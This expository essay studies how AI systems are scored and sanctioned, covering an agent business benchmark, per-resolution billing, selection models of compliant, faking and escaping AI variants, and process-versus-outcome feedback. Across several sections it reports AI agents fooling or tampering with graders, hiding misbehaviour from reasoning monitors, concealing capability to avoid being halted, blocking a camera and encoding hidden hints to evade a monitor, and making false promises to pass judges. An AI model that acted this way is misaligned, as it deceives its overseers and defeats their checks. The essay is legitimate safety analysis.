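Andon Labs has since run a test with real money and real customers, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. They therefore covered one of the things that the vending machine score had left out.

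The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money.

| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and came first because it spent the least. An agent that had left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three models. Over 77 hours, profit mostly measures spending, because a new business has costs before it has sales, though profit is a sensible measure over several years. A developer that retired the two losing models on this evidence would favour agents that do as little as possible.

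### Payment per resolved case

In customer service, an AI agent's results can affect how much its seller earns. For example, a shop uses an agent on its website to answer questions about orders, returns and bills, and pays the seller a fee for each case the agent resolves without a person. If the agent fails, the seller gets no fee but still pays the cost of running it. The penalty therefore falls on the seller, not directly on the agent.

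The definition of "resolved" matters most in such a contract, because nobody can directly observe whether a customer thinks the problem is solved. The table compares three sellers' published terms from 2024 and 2025. These terms change often, and a large buyer may negotiate its own.

| | Intercom | Zendesk | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.99 per resolution | $1.50 with a volume commitment, $2 without | Agreed with each customer |
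| What counts | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help | The AI agent handles the request without a person, and a language model judges it resolved | An outcome named in the contract, such as a resolved conversation or a cancellation avoided |
| A silent customer | Counts as resolved | After 72 hours of silence, the language model assesses the conversation | Depends on the contract |
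| Handover to a person | No charge | No charge | No charge in most cases |
| Who decides | Intercom's system, by a fixed rule | Zendesk's language model | Depends on the contract |

When someone stops replying, it is hard to tell whether their problem has gone away or they have given up. People rarely write back to say a problem has gone away, so a seller that charged only when explicitly thanked would go unpaid for much of its good work.

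Reopened cases cause a similar problem. A customer may leave on Monday believing a refund is on its way, then return on Friday because it never arrived. A contract could cancel Monday's charge, treat Friday's message as part of the same case, or let the seller bill for a second case. Under the last rule, the seller would earn twice as much if its agent needed two attempts than if it solved the problem the first time.

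### An invoice with silent customers

Suppose a hypothetical shop's AI agent handles 10,000 conversations in a month at a price of $0.99 per resolution, and a customer's silence counts as a resolution.

| How the conversation ended | Number | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirmed that the answer helped | 2,000 | $1,980 |
| The customer went silent and the problem was solved | 3,500 | $3,465 |
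| The customer went silent after giving up | 1,500 | $1,485 |
| The agent handed the case to a person | 3,000 | $0 |
| Total | 10,000 | $6,930 |

The invoice shows 7,000 resolutions, a rate of 70%. The agent actually solved 5,500 problems, or 55%, so the shop paid $1.26 per solved problem instead of $0.99. If 600 of the 1,500 customers who gave up then phoned the shop, at a cost of $6 per call, the total would rise to $10,530, or $1.91 per solved problem. The other 900 would get no help, and their loss would not appear in anyone's accounts.

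The seller can also raise its income without solving any more problems. Suppose it changes the agent so that a customer who asks for a person gets one more automatic answer first. If 500 of the 3,000 customers who used to reach a person now give up, the invoice grows by $495 and the resolution rate rises to 75%. The seller might do this unintentionally, by testing two versions of the agent and keeping the one with the higher resolution rate.

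Having a language model judge each silent conversation, as Zendesk did, should help. Suppose the model rejects 80% of the cases in which the customer gave up and 5% of those in which the customer's problem was solved. The shop would then pay for 300 failures instead of 1,500, and the seller would lose payment for 175 successes. The invoice would fall to about $5,569.

The judging model is given only the conversation. If the agent tells a customer that a refund will arrive in five days, and the customer thanks it and leaves, the transcript looks like a success whether or not the refund arrives. The model is therefore better at catching agents that fail openly than agents that make confident false promises. It also belongs to the seller, which earns more when the model is lenient.

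### Why sellers charge this way

Sellers argue that this pricing aligns their interests with their customers'. The shop pays only when the product works, so the seller has a reason to keep improving it. Business software companies traditionally charge for each employee who uses the software, but an AI agent that does its job well reduces that number, which would reduce the seller's revenue. If the seller charged for every conversation instead, the shop would also pay for the 3,000 cases the agent handed to a person and for long, useless exchanges.

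A large seller can also bear the risk, since luck largely averages out over its many cases. A shop unsure whether the agent will work risks less than it would with a fixed annual fee. The measure also partly reflects real results. In the example, 5,500 of the 7,000 billed cases were genuine, and an agent that solved more problems would earn more.

Shops can also defend themselves, because they see their own phone calls, repeat messages and lost customers and can cancel the contract if these get worse. This gives the seller a longer-term reason to keep silent failures from accumulating, provided the shop looks at these numbers and can trace them to the agent. Checking a seller's claimed results against such records is a form of inspection.

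A shop can also cheat the seller. If a handover to a person cancels the charge, the shop could let the AI agent solve the problem and then route the customer to an employee who only says goodbye. In the example, doing this with 1,000 solved cases would save the shop $990, minus the cost of the employees' time.

### Who controlled the record and who paid

The vending machine agents could not edit their own scores, because the simulator kept the account and an agent could change the balance only by buying, selling, paying or refusing to pay. Their misconduct was in how they earned the money, and the final figure was accurate. When a seller is paid per case, the figure itself may be wrong, because the seller designs the agent, often decides which cases count as successes, and sends the invoice. Intercom's fixed rule is harder to dispute than a language model's judgement, but under it Intercom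 also bills for every customer who gives up without saying so.

The consequences of a bad score also differ. GPT-5.5 finished $8,000 behind GPT-6 Astra with no penalty beyond any damage the leaderboard did to OpenAI's reputation, whereas a customer service seller loses $0.99 for each failure that counts under its contract. Per-case contracts therefore give sellers a stronger incentive than the vending machine agents had, both to solve problems and to make failures look like successes.

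In both cases, the measure left out the losses of customers who wanted their money back. The customers in the simulation existed only as text, but in real customer service the shop may not want to find the people who lost out. If a customer gives up on a $20 refund, the shop saves $20 and pays the AI's seller $0.99, so both companies gain from a case that the invoice wrongly lists as resolved. Tougher bargaining between them over the definition of "resolved" would not protect that customer, because neither company loses money when the complaint goes away.

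## How accurate and how severe a sanction must be

A company that loses $0.99 whenever its customer service agent fails has some reason to improve the agent. Raising the loss to $5 would strengthen that reason but also make it more profitable to pass off failures as successes. Two mathematical models from November 2026 calculate how accurate a sanction has to be and how severe it can get before it encourages cheating. Both describe selection among variants, so the sanction is a cut in a variant's resources or number of copies.

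### How often to catch a misaligned variant, and how much to take

In Mohseni's model, variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to people and keeps 1 − *x*. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and then take a fraction *f* of its resources. On average it keeps 1 − *qf*, so misaligned variants spread if and only if

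*qf* < *x*

Suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, misaligned variants lose 15% on average, which is too little to stop them from spreading. They keep 85% of their resources while aligned variants keep 80%, so the ratio of misaligned to aligned variants grows by about 6% each round. Misaligned variants that started as 1% of the population would reach half of it after about 76 rounds, compared with 21 rounds without sanctions. If the monitors took 50%, the average loss would be 25% and the misaligned variants would die out.

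Severity can make up for poor detection only to a limited extent. Catching 30% of misaligned variants and taking 80% of their resources works as well as catching 80% and taking 30%, because both take 24% on average. But monitors who catch fewer than 20% can't stop misaligned variants even by taking everything from those they catch. The more aligned variants give up to people, the more misaligned ones must lose. If aligned variants left people half of their resources, misaligned ones would have to lose more than half of theirs on average.

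Detection may get worse as misaligned variants spread, particularly if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that it falls in proportion, from *q*₀ when misaligned variants are very rare to *q*₀(1 − *z*) when they make up a share *z* of the population. This creates a tipping point at

*z* = 1 − *x*/(*q*₀*f*)

Suppose the monitors at first catch 80% of misaligned variants and take half of their resources. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below 50% of the population and take over if they start above it. If the monitors at first catch only 50%, this tipping point falls to 20%. One faulty update to a widely used model could push the misaligned share past 20% overnight, even though misaligned variants could never have reached that share from small numbers. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that misalignment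 doesn't spread among them too.

Mohseni's model leaves out wrongful sanctions. If the monitors catch half of the misaligned variants but penalise 10% of the aligned ones by mistake, each sanction has to take more than 48% of a variant's resources instead of 40%. Mistakes therefore raise the minimum severity but don't set a maximum. Harsher sanctions would still hurt misaligned variants more than aligned ones, because a misaligned variant in this model can't do anything to avoid detection.

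### Why a penalty can be too severe

Lo and Zhao add ways to avoid detection in a model with four kinds of variant. Compliant variants help people and give up a fraction *c* of their growth to do so. Self-directed variants devote everything to their own growth and risk the penalty. Faking variants are also self-directed, but they make themselves look compliant at a cost *k*. Escaping variants copy themselves outside human control at a cost *e*.

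People cut the growth of any variant they judge to be self-directed by a fraction *π*, the penalty. They misjudge compliant and self-directed variants at the same error rate, *ε*, and never catch the faking or escaping ones. Compared with a variant that has no costs or penalties, the four grow at these rates:

| Variant | Growth |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π* |
| Compliant | (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*) |
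| Faking | 1 − *k* |
| Escaping | 1 − *e* |

The fastest-growing kind eventually takes over. Compliance beats self-direction when

(1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*) > 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π*

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *π* gives the lower limit on the penalty:

*π* > *c*/(1 − 2*ε* + *cε*)

Adding equally frequent wrongful sanctions to Mohseni's model gives the same condition. The upper limit comes from faking. Compliance beats faking when (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*) is greater than 1 − *k*, or

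*π* < (*k* − *c*)/(*ε*(1 − *c*))

Escape gives a similar limit with *e* in place of *k*, and the cheaper of the two decides how severe the penalty can be.

In Lo and Zhao's example, complying costs 0.10, the error rate is 0.10, faking costs 0.15 and escape costs 0.20. The lower limit is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper limit is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping | Winner |
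|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 0.17 | 0.847 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 0.30 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faking |

A severe penalty backfires because it sometimes falls on compliant variants by mistake. At a penalty of 0.90, wrongful sanctions reduce their growth by 9% on average, in addition to the 10% they lose by complying. Faking variants lose 15% in total, so they grow faster on average.

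Compliant variants have their biggest lead at a penalty of about 0.17, where self-directed and faking variants grow equally slowly. A higher penalty slows the compliant variants but not the faking ones, which are then their closest rivals. If compliant and faking variants started in equal numbers, the compliant ones would outnumber the faking ones ten to one after about 57 rounds at a penalty of 0.17 and about 86 rounds at 0.30. The best penalty is therefore much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one.

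AI systems have already tried to fool their evaluators. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. These cases show that evasion is a realistic response, but they don't estimate the costs in the formal model.

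### How accuracy and the cost of faking change the limits

The next table shows the penalties at which compliance is the best option, with the cost of complying kept at 0.10 and the cost of escape at 0.20.

| Error rate | Faking costs 0.10 | Faking costs 0.12 | Faking costs 0.15 | Faking costs 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0.11 to 0.44 | 0.11 to 1 | 0.11 to 1 |
| 0.10 | None | 0.12 to 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.12 to 1 |
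| 0.20 | None | None | 0.16 to 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.50 |
| 0.30 | None | None | None | 0.23 to 0.33 |

More errors raise the lower limit on the penalty, because more self-directed variants go unpunished, and reduce the upper limit, because more compliant variants are punished. When the disadvantage from faking is 0.15, the limits meet at an error rate of about 0.27, and above that rate no penalty makes compliance win.

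A sanctioner with few results could easily exceed that error rate. A company that compares a 95% system with a 93% system on 50 results each, and tosses a coin if they tie, will pick the wrong one about 34% of the time. With the costs in this example, the company would have to collect more results before changing the penalty could help.

If faking costs no more than complying, no penalty works at any error rate. Even if people never misjudged a compliant variant, the faking variants would grow at least as fast. At the other extreme, compliance can beat faking at any penalty short of the maximum when

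*k* ≥ *c* + *ε*(1 − *c*)

The right-hand side is the cost of complying plus the average loss from wrongful sanctions at the maximum penalty. In the example it is 0.10 + 0.09, or 0.19.

Making compliance easier also helps. If a developer halved its burden to 0.05, perhaps by giving variants extra computing time for safety checks, the range would widen from 0.123–0.556 to 0.062–1. Raising the burden of faking to 0.19 would increase the upper limit by the same amount.

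### Why results that are hard to fake allow severe sanctions

A legume can cut off a bad nodule with little risk of favouring fakes, because nitrogen is hard to fake. But a yucca that dropped damaged flowers more readily would still miss the moths that cause no damage.

Suppose a customer service agent uses 10% of its resources to process refunds properly, but could make a false promise using 2%. If a grateful reply counts as a resolved case, an agent that lies will outgrow an honest one whatever the penalty for unresolved cases. If the contract counts only refunds that reach the customer's bank account, the agent has to send the money to get credit. The company can then impose a severe penalty without making lies more attractive. But a severe penalty is still wasteful, because it will sometimes hit an honest agent whose refund the bank delayed.

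Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their successors, with people deciding how much computing power each system gets. If a system gets extra computing power by deceiving its evaluators, on top of what it gets for its real ability, selection increases both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement.

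An objective measure is not always hard to fake, and it may leave out part of the job, as profit did in the vending machine tests. Making a result hard to fake also doesn't prevent escape. If faking were impossible but escape cost 0.15, the upper limit in Lo and Zhao's example would still be 0.556. A developer would need secure computers as well as a good measure before imposing a harsher penalty.

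### Who pays for careful judging

Judging AI systems accurately takes effort, but people who make no effort may benefit just as much. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Suppose 100 companies use the same AI systems, and a thorough test costs $10,000 and leads to improvements worth $500 to each company. The test creates $50,000 of value, but the company that pays for it gets only $500 of that, so no company has a financial reason to run it alone.

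Lo and Zhao model this problem with people who help AI systems recover after failures. Careful people find out which systems served human interests and help those, while others help at random. If everyone benefits equally from better AI systems, careful people put in extra effort and gain nothing extra, so selection eliminates them. The AI systems then no longer have an incentive to behave well.

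Careful judging can survive if careful people keep some of the benefit, but only if enough people already judge carefully. Suppose failures occur in 2% of AI generations (cycles of training and use), helping people reduces AI variants' growth by 5%, and the variants can't recover by themselves. Lo and Zhao's formula then implies that more than 55% of people must judge carefully before selection favours any helpful behaviour, even if the careful ones never make mistakes. Below that level, careful people spend resources on accuracy without benefiting from it.

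Legumes largely avoid this public-good problem, because a plant that penalises a poor nodule can send the carbon to a better one. A customer who switches to a better AI system benefits in the same way. The problem is worst for harms that fall on other people, since the customer may have no reason to look for them. A regulator could pay for testing with a levy on everyone who uses the systems, so that nobody would gain by leaving the testing to others.

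### What happens when sanctions end

Even if sanctions make aligned variants common, those variants may not stay common. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment erodes after people lose control over how AI systems multiply, unless people still favour aligned systems in some other way. If alignment reduces growth by 5% and one human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed variants falls over that human generation to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of its original level.

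The decline is easy to miss at first. If aligned variants start as 99% of the population, they still make up about 88% after one human generation, but only 37% after two. Lo and Zhao also simulated cases in which people kept favouring helpful systems when repairing failures, but too weakly to sustain full alignment. In these cases, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation. Selection would eventually sustain aligned shares of 48%, 20% and 38%, and the population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to them.

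Removing every self-directed variant before control ends would help, because the population would then settle on the least aligned variant still present. But training or copying errors could later create an even less aligned one. If faking variants had taken over while sanctions were in force, the population would already be self-directed when control ended, so there would be no gradual decline.

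### Behaviour that successors may not inherit

Both models assume that variants pass on their behaviour. AI systems can do this in principle. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that copies itself with variations that its descendants inherit. But developers of commercial AI systems usually make the copies themselves and retrain each new version, which can change the behaviour that the old version was selected for.

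Suppose half of all variants are honest and a sanction removes a third of the dishonest variants' copies. Selection raises the honest share from 50% to 60%. If retraining then makes a fifth of the honest variants dishonest and none of the dishonest ones honest, the share falls to 48%, so honesty declines overall even though the sanction worked. Biologists use the Price equation to separate the two effects, which here are a gain of 10 percentage points from selection and a loss of 12 from imperfect inheritance.

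The problem could be worse if AI systems design successors very unlike themselves. Harris shows that selection may then fail to improve even the quality it rewards. To prove that selection reaches the best attainable level, Harris assumes that success has an upper bound and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants like itself.

AI systems can also search for improvements themselves. In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao find that generating more candidate improvements speeds up adaptation, but toward the wrong target if the evaluator has one. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake. Suppose a lineage grows fastest when its copies divide equally between two strategies, but a faulty evaluator leads it to a 60:40 split. By the paper's formula, the lineage loses only about 2% of its growth per generation. A rival with the right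 split that started as 1% of the population would need roughly 225 generations to catch up. Long before then, a search could do harm by finding changes that only look like improvements.

### Costs that change and fakes that people sometimes catch

Lo and Zhao's example keeps costs fixed, but the cost of faking good work may fall as AI systems become more capable. At a penalty of 0.60, compliance does better than faking when faking costs 0.19, but worse when it costs 0.15. A developer that kept the penalty the same while its systems improved could therefore start selecting for fakes. It might not notice, because the fakes would pass the same tests.

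The assumption that people never catch fakes matters even more. If surprise checks catch 5% of faking variants and the developer penalises them like any other self-directed variant, this removes the upper limit under the original costs. Even at the maximum penalty, compliant variants grow faster than faking ones, at 0.810 compared with 0.8075.

If faking takes less effort than complying, severe penalties can work better than mild ones when occasional checks catch some of the fakes. When faking takes 0.05 units of effort and the checks catch 20% of fakes, complying is the better option only if the penalty is above 0.50. The danger of severe penalties therefore comes mostly from fakes that escape every check. Developers who can detect a modest share of fakes have much more freedom to set severe penalties.

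### Systems that anticipate penalties

The two selection models leave out foresight, which could make sanctions more effective. A system that expects a penalty may behave well without ever receiving one. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that even a misaligned system would then trade with people instead of stealing from them.

Suppose such a system gains 5 by trading. If it steals, it gains 8 if nobody responds and loses 3 if people punish it. People lose 10 if they accept the theft and 4 if they recover the goods and punish the system. They would therefore punish it, so a system that understands this will trade. If punishing it meant losing 12, they would accept the theft and the system would steal. Increasing the threatened penalty wouldn't help unless people were willing to bear the loss from imposing it. A threat to shut down every data centre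 over a small theft, for example, would be severe but hard to believe.

Foresight can also lead a system to hide its ability so that people don't halt it. In Mohseni's model, if being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the system and evaluators see through 40% of attempts to hide, the system will hide whenever the disadvantages of hiding add up to less than 60. Aligned systems do this too, so catching a system hiding its ability doesn't show that it is misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt a system based only on its capability.

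### Whether people can impose costs at all

A sanction requires leverage, which in Mohseni's model comes from what people supply, such as labour, chips and electricity, and from the damage they can do if cooperation breaks down. An AI population that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

share people need < output lost without people + output people can destroy

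with the last two measured as fractions of what the AI population could produce using all resources.

Suppose people need a third of all resources to be as well off as before. If AI systems would lose 20% of their output without human cooperation, and people could destroy another 20% in a conflict, the total of 40% is more than the third people need. If the systems become ten times as productive while the damage people can do stays the same, the share people could destroy falls to 2%, and the total of 22% is too small. Mohseni also expects AI systems to need human cooperation less, since they may eventually do all the work and use robots to build their own chips.

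Mohseni assumes this decline in leverage and defends it, but doesn't derive it from the model. New jobs that only people can do might keep appearing. AI could also make resources more useful to people. If people could use resources ten times as productively, the share they need in Mohseni's formula would fall from a third to a thirtieth, and leverage of 22% would be plenty. But once AI systems don't need people at all and people can't hurt them, a system that doesn't care about people has no reason to give them even a thirtieth.

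Only groups that AI systems can't replace have much leverage over them, which also limits who can impose sanctions. If several groups can supply the same chips, the systems can buy from whichever demands the least, so no single group has much leverage. A single customer who cancels a subscription has little power for the same reason. Suppliers acting together, or a government that controls access to computing power, could impose a much larger loss. Whether other people benefit would depend on how the suppliers or government used that power.

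People might also lose the ability to sanction AI by relying on it too much, and more reliable AI could make this more likely. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which people can impose a penalty of 0.50 if all of them keep skills that don't depend on AI, and proportionally less if fewer do. If complying lowers an AI's payoff by 0.20 and people judge perfectly, at least 40% of people must stay independent for AI to do better by complying. Independence reduces people's growth by 30% but protects them when AI fails. If serious failures have a 15% chance of happening in each human generation, selection keeps half of the people independent, which is enough. If the chance falls to 6%, only a fifth stay independent and the penalty falls to 0.10, which is too small to make complying the better option.

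Thompson is more optimistic about what happens after sanctions stop working. If several powerful AI systems compete, people can move away from one that takes too much. A single system may still leave people enough to remain productive, because it can then take more later. Suppose it can take 10 now and 2 in every later period, or 6 in every period. It will choose the steady 6 if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. People could also insist on being paid before they produce more than they need to survive.

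All three arguments require the AI system to want something that people produce. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient system to limit the harm it does to them, but it isn't clear what they could offer such a system. If the system still wants their output, Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to, because Thompson asks whether people can avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they will be at least as well off as they were before AI. If a patient system took most of what people produced but kept them alive and working, they would avoid catastrophe but be worse off than before AI.

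## What inspection adds to judging by results

People with enough leverage to penalise AI systems still have to decide which ones deserve it. Two systems can get the same result by very different methods, and a sanction based only on the result treats them alike. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether to judge the result, the method or both.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives several arguments for process evaluation. One is that training on results favours whichever methods produce good results most easily, even if people don't understand them or wouldn't approve of them. For example, an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judged each of its actions separately, it would gain nothing from changing what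 users want next month. A developer could instead penalise manipulation, but only where they can detect it, and gradual changes in people's tastes are hard to measure.

Process evaluation is also possible before any results exist. Engineers can assess the reasoning behind a flood defence plan today, although the flood that tests it may be decades away.

The main drawback of inspection is that evaluators have to understand the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. A developer can score a system's chip layouts by their size and power use, but judging how the system arrived at them takes detailed expert knowledge. If the system found a better method than the experts knew, they might mark it wrong.

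### Why results are harder to flatter

An inspector can mistake polished work for good work. Kazeev and Phan argue that judging by results avoids this problem because a result "cannot be flattered". Advice doesn't lower a patient's blood pressure by sounding confident. An AI system can then exploit only the gap between the result and its measurement, but that gap can be large, as it was when the measured profit left out unpaid refunds.

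Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how well AI judges could assess an AI agent's changes to its work without seeing the results. The agent repeatedly changed its work to get better results from simulated users, but had no access to the simulator. It called all 54 of its changes improvements, but 56% of them brought no gain or made things worse. The strongest judge read the whole work, each change and its own earlier verdicts. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted had made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

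On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the judge stopped accepting bad changes, so its main problem had been missing information. When the simulated results decided which changes to keep, the agent did almost as well if it learned only the verdict (an average of 110) as when it also saw the numbers (113). This was a small pilot with one agent, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

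Kazeev and Phan recognise that a system can improve its results by lying. Patients may be more likely to keep taking a medicine if they think it works better than it does, so a system judged only on their health could learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan would therefore require systems to be honest even when lying would improve results. But then someone has to check what the system told the patients, which is process evaluation.

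### Experiments with maths problems

Maths problems are convenient for comparing the two approaches because a computer can check the answer and a person can check the steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used word problems for schoolchildren. They trained one model to imitate solutions written by people. They had another model write many solutions to each problem, then trained it on those that reached the right answer.

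The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, but their reasoning differed. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model, one on final answers and the other on people's judgements of each step. The last two rows of the table show the results of using these reward models both to train the problem-solving model and to choose among its solutions.

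| Feedback | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model that learned from final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then a reward model that learned from step judgements | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The figures for faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. In the first two rows, the rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if we count only the errors that both raters saw, and 31.7% and 18.0% if we count those that either saw. The model trained on final answers did worse by either count.

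The third row is surprising because the reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, not on judgements of individual steps. Its scores nevertheless agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step may be easier than working out the answer. Checking answers alone therefore provided much of the benefit of inspection. But Uesato and colleagues warn that maths may be unusually well suited to judging by results, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other kinds of work, a bad method such as manipulation can improve the measured result.

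In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage for process evaluation on harder problems. They had people judge about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and trained a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with 20 steps, each 99% likely to be correct, scored 82%. The team used these scores to choose among many solutions that another model had written.

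The reward model trained on individual reasoning steps chose correct solutions for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to the amount of information in each label. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks the answer as wrong. A step label also shows where the first mistake was. The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both kinds of feedback. Step labels did better at every amount of data tested.

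Neither experiment tested inspection by people who didn't know the correct result. The people who judged steps for Lightman and colleagues could see the correct final answer, and those working for Uesato and colleagues had a full reference solution. Lightman and colleagues also didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment can't show whether that model would have learned to exploit the step scores.

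### Reasoning models trained on final answers

Later models showed how far developers could get by rewarding final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. During training, its accuracy on an American maths contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

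R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. They had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to judge as correct or incorrect, and models learned to exploit an AI judge, which then needed retraining.

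Recent evidence suggests that right answers with bad reasoning are less of a problem in the best models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning. In its own tests, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had the right answer but contained an error. In 22 of them, the model corrected the error, the error didn't affect the conclusion, or it was in a side remark or abandoned approach. Only two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. Such errors are still hard to catch because knowing the right answer doesn't help a monitor find them.

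Some work, such as a proof, has no final answer to check apart from the argument itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find faults in proofs, with a further check on whether the faults were real. Without that check, the model sometimes invented faults. A computer can check proofs written in Lean, so they don't need a model to judge them.

It is harder to judge the steps of an AI agent that acts in the world. If an agent compares prices at three airlines before booking a flight, it is hard to tell whether the third search was worth the time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers must use the eventual outcome to estimate whether an agent's action was correct. People's judgements are also slow and expensive to collect. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to generate step labels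 automatically, including deriving them from final answers. Feedback on steps may therefore contain the same faults as feedback on results.

Rewarding steps can also change what a system tries to do. An AI research assistant that earns a point for every source it reads will keep reading after it has enough evidence to answer. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition for avoiding this. At every point in a task, each action that leads to the highest total step reward must also lead to the best final result.

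One way to meet the condition is to score the assistant's progress and reward each step by the change in that score. If the assistant gains three points for finding a useful source and loses three for discarding it, repeatedly finding and discarding the source earns nothing. If every task also starts and ends with the same progress score, the step rewards add up to zero whatever the assistant does, so only the reward for the final result can make one method score higher than another. This leaves the goal unchanged, along with any fault in how the developer measures the final result.

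### Limiting how far later results shape training

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to stop AI systems from learning harmful multi-step plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to do something now that makes a later reward easier to get. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's prediction of how useful it will be.

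Suppose an AI system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Good tests earn 1 point whether or not they cover difficult cases. The program then earns another point if the tests are easy, but only 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours easy tests, which lead to a total of 2 points rather than 1.6. MONA scores the tests separately, so both kinds earn 1 point and the system gains nothing by making them easy. If the overseer adds 0.2 points for thoroughness, training favours thorough tests.

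Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods on three tasks. The first two used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid simulation. In each language task, both methods used the same feedback.

| Task | Shortcut | After ordinary training | After training with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Write correct but easy tests | High score in training, poor results on separate tests | Lower score in training, better results on separate tests |
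| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hint at the nationality in the rewritten text | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers created data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but its summaries described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. An inspector who checked only for forbidden words would have approved these summaries.

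MONA stopped working when the approval depended on an action's results. In one experiment, the researchers scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking whether it was correct. The hints about nationality returned because they helped the copy decide correctly. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action looks useful before seeing its results.

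This is nearly the opposite of simulated hindsight, in which Liang and colleagues showed raters the consequences of a shopping assistant's advice. Hindsight helps when an answer sounds better than it is. MONA can't prevent such answers, because one that flatters the overseer can earn approval in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight combined with other safeguards is safer for future systems that are more capable than people. That is plausible for plans whose real effects nobody would notice, but in the shopping experiments people could easily recognise a bad outcome once they saw it.

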